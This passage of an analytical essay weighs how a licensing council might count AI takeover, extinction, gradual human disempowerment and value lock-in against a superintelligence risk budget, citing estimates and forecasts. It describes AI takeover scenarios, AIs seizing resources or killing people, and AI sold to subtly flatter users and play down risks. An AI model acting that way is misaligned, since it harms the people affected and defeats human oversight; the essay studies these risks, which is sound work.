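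John Clark Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's distribution, in which an AI kills billions and spares billions. He expects people to fight back once the oceans start to heat up, and either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit the damage from a disaster until it overwhelms them, after which deaths can rise suddenly. Levin compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. A rogue AI might also be irrational, as today's models often seem to be when they defy people, and might destroy humanity even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

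Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo. If a takeover happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. The argument about resistance is persuasive for an AI that is only somewhat stronger than its opponents, but less so for one that could disarm everybody in an afternoon, because that AI would face no resistance and could be either careless or kind.

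These disagreements would decide whether a project went ahead. Suppose that assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 3%, leave other dangers aside, and reject any project with an extinction risk above 1%. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the extinction risk is 0.75% and the project passes. In Levin's estimates, extinction or a tiny remnant is the outcome in almost four in five of the futures where more than 1% of people die. If the same proportion holds for takeovers, the risk is more than 2% and the project fails. Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements of this kind should not change what most people do, because a takeover would be very bad either way. But an extinction-only rule would make the decision depend most on how an AI would treat people after defeating them, which no safety test could observe in advance.

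The rule would also give developers a poor incentive. They could reduce extinction risk by training their AI to care slightly more about human survival, without making a takeover any less likely. If the chance of extinction after a takeover fell from 25% to 5%, a project with a 15% chance of takeover would pass. On Greenblatt's estimates, takeovers that don't cause extinction kill about 2.8 billion people on average, and an extinction-only budget would not count those deaths.

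### Christiano's figures and a 1% cap

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers, and once led alignment research at OpenAI. In 2023 he published separate estimates for several bad outcomes because people kept asking him for a single estimate. In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

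| Christiano's 2023 estimate | Probability | Reduction needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 20-fold |
| AI takeover | 22% | 22-fold |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 46-fold |

The 22% is the sum of a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that later systems, built by those AIs, do. The 20% is the sum of 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. To reach 46%, Christiano added the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths, and 15% for everything else that could go permanently wrong, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments or a society that drives itself mad. The figures account for expected efforts to prevent disaster, so they are close to estimates of residual risk. Christiano also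 warned readers to treat them as having half a significant figure.

None of the three estimates is for extinction. "Most humans" meant more than half, and Christiano later said he had been imprecise in treating the 9% as the chance that everyone dies. Multiplying a 22% chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover yields a rough extinction risk of 5.5%. Other causes could add up to 9 points, for a total between 5.5% and 14.5%. A developer who faced that risk would need to cut it about 5- to 15-fold to meet a 1% cap on extinction, compared with 46-fold if the cap covered every way of ruining the future.

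Christiano's warnings have since become more urgent. OpenAI's nonprofit board appointed him in September 2026. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wrote at the time that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control to "an acceptable level". In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In 2023 he had given takeover about the same chance if nobody tried to prevent it, but with no three-year limit.

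Asked a week later for a figure for the next year, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

All of these figures are for takeover. In the lecture, as Wells quotes it, Christiano defined this as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions, with people as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but said a takeover would end human self-determination even if they did not. His September statement also distinguished loss of control from death, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).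 He expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and said "most people could die" if that happened. A council that counted only extinction would have to estimate what share of takeovers kill everyone before it could use his 10%.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, has the same problem. It polled 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. An answer of 5% could mean a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment, or a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 4.5%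 chance of disempowerment. Only the second would satisfy a 1% cap on extinction.

Small changes in wording altered the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked a different group about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Respondents probably found the danger easier to imagine when the question named a cause. The median also doubled in the 2022 survey. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

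Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects make the totals less reliable. They cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, which is fairly normal for a survey of its size. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make the respondents expert forecasters.

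Writers who quote these results often drop the second half of the question. The 5% median for extinction in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* may be an example. If it comes from this survey, it is too high for extinction alone. Different audiences can also give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range among people at a Harvard University event, who were asked before it began. They had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years after the survey's respondents, and their version of the question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded".

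Some forecasts do separate the outcomes, or at least say clearly which one they cover.

| Group | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
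| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
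| AI experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

The February 2026 figure comes from 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting of leaders in the field. The organisers had invited people who already worried about such risks, so the median is weak evidence of what experts in general think. In the comments, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count disempowerment if human values still had a major influence. The respondents were therefore estimating different things, and their median does not give a probability of extinction.

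The May–June 2026 figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Its rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, is the more relevant one to a decision about superintelligence. But its catastrophe question covers outcomes from 800 million deaths to extinction, and the institute did not ask about extinction separately. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried participants gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Existential catastrophe included permanent collapse as well as extinction, but not a stable dictatorship with billions of subjects.

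This leaves the 2022 tournament as the clearest comparison, although its forecasts predate four years of rapid progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on shorter-term questions, thought it would be much harder for AI to kill everyone than to kill 10% of people. Hadshar reports that their reasons included the difficulty of the logistics, the likelihood that people would defend themselves, and the millions who live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Participants who expected worse noted that an AI might have to succeed only once, and pointed to engineered viruses, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, and AIs using up resources that people need to live.

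Under a 1% cap, a project would pass on the superforecasters' figures if only extinction counted, but fail if the deaths of a tenth of humanity counted too. On the experts' figures, it would fail either way. But most of these forecasts allowed for the possibility that nobody will build very advanced AI, and a licensing body has to assume that somebody will. Hadshar reports that in a follow-up survey, superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Their median rose from 0.225% to 1%, which equals the cap.

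## Adding permanent human disempowerment

By Greenblatt's estimates, about three-quarters of AI takeovers would leave some people alive, so a budget that counts only extinction would leave out those takeovers. Adding permanent disempowerment would include them, along with slower losses of power in which no AI ever rebels. But people often give up power without any disaster, so drafters need to know which losses matter.

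### What it means to lose power

Bales begins by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to act is the capacity to do a wide range of things, such as finding food and shelter, making friends and building a good life.

Power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, but with their consent and to help their careers. Bales calls illegitimate power over people domination. People suffer incapacitation when they lose the power to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a whole, when people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

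Someone could suffer one of these without the others. If an AI fed and entertained everyone but never consulted them, people's daily lives would go well, but humanity would lose its say. A budget's entry for permanent disempowerment is closest to disenfranchisement, because both concern the ability to decide a collective future. The match is inexact because Bales would say that humanity still has influence when one human dictator holds all of it. Drafters who want to count that case need a separate entry for concentrated power.

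One party can gain power to act without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more too. People expect advanced AI to seek this kind of power because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. That alone doesn't show that AI will disempower people, and anyone who predicts that it will has to explain how.

### Sudden takeover with survivors

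One explanation is that an AI might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that this would require an AI of middling ability. A weak AI could not control people, while a very strong one would have little use for their work and people would pose little threat to it. Even an AI of middling ability might prefer to hire people and trade with them, because a war would be destructive and the AI might lose.

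The other explanation is competition for resources, which applies however strong the AI is. An AI whose goals extended far across space and time might take land, energy and raw materials that people need, even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to it. An AI with modest goals would have no reason to take them. Bales considers it an open question which kind of goals future systems will have, and finds the case for radical disempowerment speculative.

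At worst, survivors might be captives in a shelter on a ruined planet. In the mildest case Bales describes, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. The AIs might spare the Earth because they cared slightly about people, or because people still had weapons that made conquest too risky. Humanity would govern itself and might flourish, but it would have a say in almost nothing that happened in the galaxy. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment.

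On Greenblatt's figures, the earlier project with a 3% chance of takeover passed at a 1% threshold. It would fail under an inclusive budget, which counts the full 3% because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. For the project to pass, the developer would have to make the takeover itself less likely.

However, assessors could not simply copy a forecaster's estimate of takeover risk. The definition used by Redwood Research's Greenblatt excludes cases where AIs acquire power by paying or trading for it and largely keep their side of the deal. An estimate based on that definition would omit cases where people permanently sold their power or lost it through inaction.

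### Gradual disempowerment

The slower route begins with AI that works as intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well mainly because these systems need people to run. People also steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The benefit of being needed is easy to overlook because people always have been.

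In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because many strangers earn a living supplying it, and can pay for it because someone finds that person's work useful. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and companies gain less from serving households. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers even more reason to use AI.

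A harmful creed that ruined its followers has always eventually run out of followers. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could also remove this cultural safeguard by keeping such a creed spreading however badly it treated people.

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even dictators need police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare future states to those that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines for policing would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant.

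Using one of these systems to correct another can create a new problem. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can afford to buy things again, but good government is now more important because they depend on the state for their living. It is also less secure because the state no longer depends on them for revenue.

Permanent disempowerment could leave people comfortable or kill them. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. If everyone died as a result, the case would already count as extinction.

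Humans could be permanently disempowered even if every AI obeys its owner. A retailer might tell its AI to cut costs, and a film studio might tell its AI to hold viewers' attention. If both AIs do as instructed, their owners will be satisfied, and either owner would fall behind competitors by switching its AI off. The harm comes from millions of such choices combined, and no single owner can undo it. Aligning each AI more closely with its owner's wishes would not help and might speed up the disempowerment.

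Humans can also be disempowered without an AI ending up in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability through disruption alone, and AI far below superintelligence could cause such disruption. A council that kept its ban on superintelligence might therefore still face gradual disempowerment.

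### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. Workers would lose their wages, but the income would go to the people who own companies and other assets. If AIs earned wages too, governments could tax them at more than half. Human customers would still decide which culture sold because they would have most of the money. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and should be able to agree to stop the process. Davidson concludes that the process would leave a small human elite in charge unless the AI was misaligned.

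Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and formal authority can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has almost no say in how the money is spent. But English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a war against Parliament before it executed him, and an elite that saw its power slipping might also fight.

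Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its owner wants, every AI could be aligned and competition could still lead humanity to an outcome nobody chose. Gradual disempowerment is much less plausible if aligned AIs also tell people plainly where they are heading and help them agree on something better. Davidson describes leaders who have AI advisers of this second kind.

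Davidson also describes a version of the scenario that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that does not seek power but subtly flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. Customers like it and adopt beliefs that justify using it, such as that an AI's own pointless projects are a fine use of resources. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and fall behind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a plausible early stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even though the AI has distorted the values expressed in the teams' work.

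Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the scenario leaves out society's reaction. All its feedback loops make matters worse, as if people would slide towards catastrophe without organising against it. Jedlička expects protest movements and serious conflict, some of it provoked by the mere expectation of advanced AI. The bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain fit that prediction. This is a good reason to lower the probability of permanent disempowerment, but it does not refute the argument. The process that disempowers people also weakens their ability to resist, so opponents would have to win early. A strike is useless against an employer who no longer needs workers, and a state with automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.

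Davidson thinks people can leave much of this work until the problem appears, since it would develop slowly and they could use AI to help. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that a society that already has a poor grasp of the facts might not recognise the drift or coordinate against it. Another reason for a licensing council not to wait is that it has to estimate the risk before it grants permission.

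Estimates vary widely. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If assessors put the larger risk at 3%, this disempowerment adds 0.3%, almost a third of a 1% budget. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. Both figures are personal judgements, and a council would need much better evidence before relying on either.

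### Whether disempowerment belongs on the list

The main argument for counting permanent disempowerment is that most of the future's value could be lost even if everyone survives. In Bales's galactic case, people keep one planet in a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars. If the AIs do nothing worthwhile with the rest, the loss on the total view is nearly as large as the loss from extinction. Kulveit and colleagues similarly imagine an economy that grows rapidly while almost all its activity serves ends that mean nothing to people. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, goes further, holding that no reward could adequately compensate for lost autonomy.

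Whether permanent disempowerment would destroy more than half the value of a good future varies with one's ethical view. On the total view, it depends on what the AIs do, since their civilisation might itself be good if they have lives worth living. Bales grants that once such AIs existed, it might even be just for them to have more influence than humans, but adds that people deciding whether to create them need not find that prospect desirable. On a person-affecting view, comfortable survivors might have lost little, since most people today have almost no influence over world affairs and still value their lives. Someone with a suffering-focused view would object mainly if the AIs caused misery.

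In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov argues for keeping extinction separate from disempowerment because "doom" can mean either. Many people already feel powerless and content, and they may not mind staying powerless or may think it unavoidable even in a good future. If campaigners warn of "existential risk" and mean extinction, an opponent can reply that people will probably survive, and the two sides then argue about different things. Nesov therefore wants the movement against AI killing everyone to stay focused on extinction.

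This is a good argument for labeling extinction and disempowerment separately, but not for leaving disempowerment out of the budget. Assessors can publish a probability for each and count both against the budget. Nesov does not regard disempowerment as harmless. The good future he describes gives people the resources and freedom to become more than human if they choose, with no fixed limit on how much they could come to matter. He also thinks that many arguments that AI will cause extinction still support near-certain disempowerment if AIs care just enough about humanity to preserve it.

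If every future with superintelligence involves some loss of human power, a broad definition of disempowerment would use up the whole risk budget and amount to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Disempowerment should be on the list of bad outcomes, but its definition has to exclude handovers of power that people have good reason to want.

### Guardians, votes and reversible handovers

Hard cases should count against the budget only if people cannot take the power back, because a mistake they can correct is not a permanent loss. How heavily a case counts can then depend on whether people freely agreed to give up the power and how well those affected live.

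| Case | Can people take power back? | Did they agree? | How do they live? | Charge to an inclusive budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI seizes power and mistreats survivors | No | No | Badly | Full probability |
| AI takes the galaxy and leaves people the Earth | No | No | Possibly well | Full probability, with a disputed weight |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Only to single steps | Well or badly | Full probability |
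| Benevolent guardian that nobody can remove | No | No | Well | Full probability, with a lower weight |
| Permanent handover by a free vote | No | The majority did | Probably well | Full probability, with a lower weight |
| Handover that people can reverse | Yes | Yes | Probably well | Only the chance that reversal fails |

The benevolent guardian is the most disputed case. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that even a superintelligence guaranteed never to want to harm people would leave them unfree, like the pets of kind owners, because it would still be able to harm them. The argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which one party dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never does. On this account, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can effectively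 contest its decisions. Citizens can remove a government, if necessary by overthrowing it, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to limit its power.

Luck (2025), in *Freedom, AI and God*, defends the guardian by comparing a friendly superintelligence to a benevolent god. Luck concludes that if living under such a being were bad, it would not be because people had less freedom, provided the right kind of agent had reduced their freedom (quoted in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*). That agent would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

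Suppose assessors see a 2% chance that a project ends in permanent rule by a guardian, and a 20% chance that any such guardian later proves cruel or mistaken. Someone who agrees with Sparrow would count the whole 2% against the budget, while someone who cares only about how people fare would count 0.4%. With a 1% threshold, the first would reject the project and the second would accept it. Counting the full 2% is more prudent, because the lower figure requires assessors to judge the guardian's character for all time before anyone has built it, and nobody could remove the guardian if they were wrong.

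A handover by vote has some consent behind it, but weaker consent than a personal choice. People who freely become uploads decide only for themselves, whereas a majority that gives power away for good also decides for the people it outvotes and for everyone born later. Even when people decide only for themselves, courts in most countries would refuse to enforce a slavery contract they had signed willingly. Voters might also get most of their information from the AI systems they were voting to empower. *Who's in Charge?* argues that deferring to AI is not disempowering in itself, but can be if it leads people to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgements that are not really their own. Gradual disempowerment has even weaker consent behind it, because people agree to thousands of small delegations and never vote on their combined effect.

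A handover that people can reverse should not in itself count against the risk budget. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* excludes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment. It does not require people to supervise every decision, only to have a practical ability to shape the main objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For instance, a city could let AI run its whole transport system and still decide what the system is for. Davidson thinks refusing such help could be a grave mistake, because a well-aligned AI would make better decisions than people do and could increase people's real control over events.

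The budget should count the chance that humanity hands power to AI and cannot take it back. If there is a 40% chance that humanity hands most of government to AI on terms meant to be reversible, and a 2% chance that it then cannot take power back, the budget should count 0.8%. The 2% figure is likely to grow with time, as people forget how to do the work and institutions reorganise around the AI. A constitutional clause allowing humans to take power back would be poor evidence that they could. Assessors should ask who could run the power grid without the AI, whether the armed forces would still follow a human order to shut it down, and when anyone last practised shutting it down.

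## Adding value lock-in

Even if people avoid permanent disempowerment, they could forever lose their say over a single question if a rule or creed became locked in. Before counting such futures against the risk budget, its drafters have to decide whether anything could last that long and how to distinguish harmful permanence from useful permanence.

### How a rule could become unchangeable

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give the fullest account in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and conclude that an institution run by such AI could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, but say much less about how likely it is. Superintelligence would be more capable than the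 AI they assume.

The institution would first have to preserve its original purpose. Written constitutions do this imperfectly, because once the authors die, nobody can ask them about cases they did not foresee. An AI that had learned the founders' intentions in detail could answer such questions, and the institution could store exact copies of it. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that most copies are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. Keeping copies on several continents would also protect the data from any local disaster.

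The AI would then have to keep its goal while it learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step, because an AI's values might be hard to separate from everything else it knows, as people's are. The institution could restart the original version of the AI for each hard case, brief several copies in different ways and follow the majority. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If new ideas still threatened to change the AI's goal, the institution could halt progress in philosophy and even in technology.

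Finally, the institution would need enforcers. Past regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology helped their rivals or their own soldiers changed sides. A world government staffed by loyal AI would have no foreign enemies on Earth and no ageing officials, and its police would not tire or change sides. It could also afford to watch everyone. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting computing power roughly equal to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and they expected the price to fall a lot.

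Value lock-in doesn't require a tyrant. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would enforce it. People might also choose the values of the digital minds they create, and perhaps of their own children. Opinions have often changed because younger generations replaced older ones and disagreed with them, and that source of change could disappear.

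Settling space could also lock in values, as MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Whoever holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, who would have to hit targets from light years away. The defender could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If such defenses work, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, and so could each owner's values. That division might come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

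Lock-in could also begin before the technology to make it permanent was complete. A government confident of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. Assessors who looked only for technology that guaranteed permanence would notice the danger too late.

### Whether the effects would last

History gives some reason to doubt this. Thorstad points out in *The scope of longtermism* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after American bombing, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam. Scholars who look for lasting effects of past events find few, and some of their best examples, such as the plough's influence on gender roles, remain controversial. Someone who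 extends this pattern to the far future will expect the effects of even a world dictatorship to fade eventually, and will treat extinction as the only permanent loss.

MacAskill replies that advanced AI could remove causes of past change, including death, unreliable successors, foreign rivals and new inventions. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. MacAskill and Assadi add that if only the end of civilisation had lasting effects, there would be no reason to worry about the long-term effects of an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably carry on a civilisation of their own. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

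The economist Robin Hanson is less convinced. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members and still change their values. Software is also immortal, yet it rots. This is a good objection to the idea that immortality alone would keep an AI's values from changing, but Finnveden and colleagues also rely on resets, testing and supervision. Still, an old program usually fails because everything around it has changed, and an AI enforcing an old constitution would face the same difficulty. Its makers might have to stop the rest of the world from changing, and many rulers would decide that this takes too many resources. Assessors should therefore treat lock-in as a real possibility without assuming that everyone who could achieve it would try.

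Thorstad's second argument concerns effects that do last. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. When people cannot tell whether an effect will be good or bad, its possible benefits and harms largely cancel out in their estimate of its expected value. They don't cancel out in a risk budget, which adds up the chances of bad outcomes without subtracting the chances of good ones. A 2% chance of a terrible lock-in would use 2 percentage points of the budget even if a wonderful one were equally likely. But the Carthage example raises a different problem for the budget, because assessors can't count only the bad lasting effects if they can't tell which ones are bad.

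### Good lock-in and bad lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would probably lock something in. The world might develop differently forever if an American project built it rather than a Chinese one, even if neither country intended to lock anything in. If every lock-in counted, a safe project with an estimated 40% chance of settling some important feature of the future would far exceed a 1% threshold, and so would any project that replaced it.

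A permanent ban on superintelligence is also meant to fix something for ever, so refusing permission would not avoid the problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a constitution that guarantees basic rights might be worth making permanent. In a passage that Hanson quotes from *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox: people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

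Counting only bad lock-in would require knowing which values are bad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of hypothetical AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people at the time would not have noticed. A panel that listed bad values in 1960 would have left out some that its own members held, and a panel today would probably make the same mistake.

MacAskill offers a partial answer in another passage from the book, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). If lock-in is coming anyway, he would push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". That is a sensible default but not a neutral one. The review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness is itself a value, often a controversial one, and that future generations may regret it. A believer who thinks scripture has settled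 the important questions, for example, would see no reason to keep them open.

### Testing three rules on a treaty about digital minds

To compare the possible solutions, suppose that the two leading powers build superintelligence and then sign a treaty that makes every digital mind the permanent property of whoever runs it. Each country trains its police and military AIs to enforce the treaty, so neither can withdraw. People still elect governments and decide everything else, so this is not permanent disempowerment.

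In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could reproduce much faster than people and live in many more places. If digital beings can suffer, then on the total view the treaty could destroy more than half the value of a good future, and someone with a suffering-focused view might think the treaty worse than extinction. On a strict person-affecting view, it would matter much less, because most of its victims do not exist yet.

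The opposite treaty could be just as serious a mistake, and nobody yet knows which of the two would be wrong. If every digital mind had a permanent right to vote, digital minds would soon outnumber people and decide every election. That might be fair if they had experiences of their own, but if they felt nothing, humanity would have given control of its future to machines with no interests to protect.

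#### Counting the loss of error correction

Drafters could count only lock-in that removes the means of correcting errors. Both treaties would then count, and assessors would not have to find out what digital minds feel. They would ask whether people could discover a mistake, argue about it openly and change the law. If a later conference could amend a treaty, only the probability that amendment failed would count against the budget, as with a reversible handover of power. A ban on superintelligence would not count as lock-in if a future parliament could repeal it.

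Assessors would have to look beyond the amendment clause. MacAskill expects companies to train their AIs not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. Those AIs might then never complain, even if they had the best reason to. Assessors would have better evidence if independent researchers could study digital minds and publish their findings, and if the enforcing AIs had obeyed an amendment in a realistic trial. Secrecy would also count against a project, since the subjects of Greaves's Secret Lock-in never learned that they had anything to correct.

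This rule also needs a minimum level of potential harm, because a treaty that permanently fixed the calendar would remove the means of correction without doing much harm. A lock-in could count only if a wrong answer to the question it settles might destroy more than half the value of a good future. Assessors can often judge how much depends on a question without knowing the answer. They should count the full probability of a treaty even if it seems equally likely to be right or wrong, because halving the probability would again require them to judge the treaty's values.

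The rule's main drawback is that it treats good permanent laws like bad ones. A permanent ban on torturing digital minds would count against the budget, although hardly anyone would want to repeal it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A ban on torture that only a 90% majority could repeal would probably last a very long time, but people could still change it if they discovered they had misunderstood something important.

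#### Counting the lack of consent

Another rule would count only lock-in that someone imposes without broad consent, but this rule can exclude a dangerous treaty and count a safer one. If 80% of voters in every country approved the property treaty, it would not count against the budget, even though the mistake would be just as permanent and the digital minds would have had no vote. A more cautious treaty that later generations could amend would count if the two governments imposed it.

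Consent to lock-in may also be hard to recognise, as with a vote to hand power to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that persuasive AI systems might determine almost everything that voters believe. Real consent is still a reason to give lock-in a lower weight, but it is a poor test of whether people could recover from a mistake.

#### Requiring laws to expire

The drafters could also leave lock-in off the list and refuse permission unless major laws about superintelligence included reauthorisation clauses. Such a clause makes a law lapse after a set period unless lawmakers approve it again. MacAskill suggests a period of 20 years or a certain amount of computation. Measuring by computation would suit a world whose digital inhabitants think much faster than people. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years, because he thought the earth belonged to the living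 generation.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, is a working precedent. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A 20-year limit on the property treaty would give people time to learn whether digital minds can suffer, but it would also give the owners 20 years to grow rich on unpaid digital labour and buy support for renewal. The drafters would have to say what happens if the treaty lapses, because without a replacement law the owners might simply keep the minds they already control. If the treaty instead protected digital minds, expiry could be harmful, since owners would get regular chances to end the protection. An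 expiry clause also can't prevent lock-in that happens without a treaty, such as a company claiming distant stars before any law covers them.

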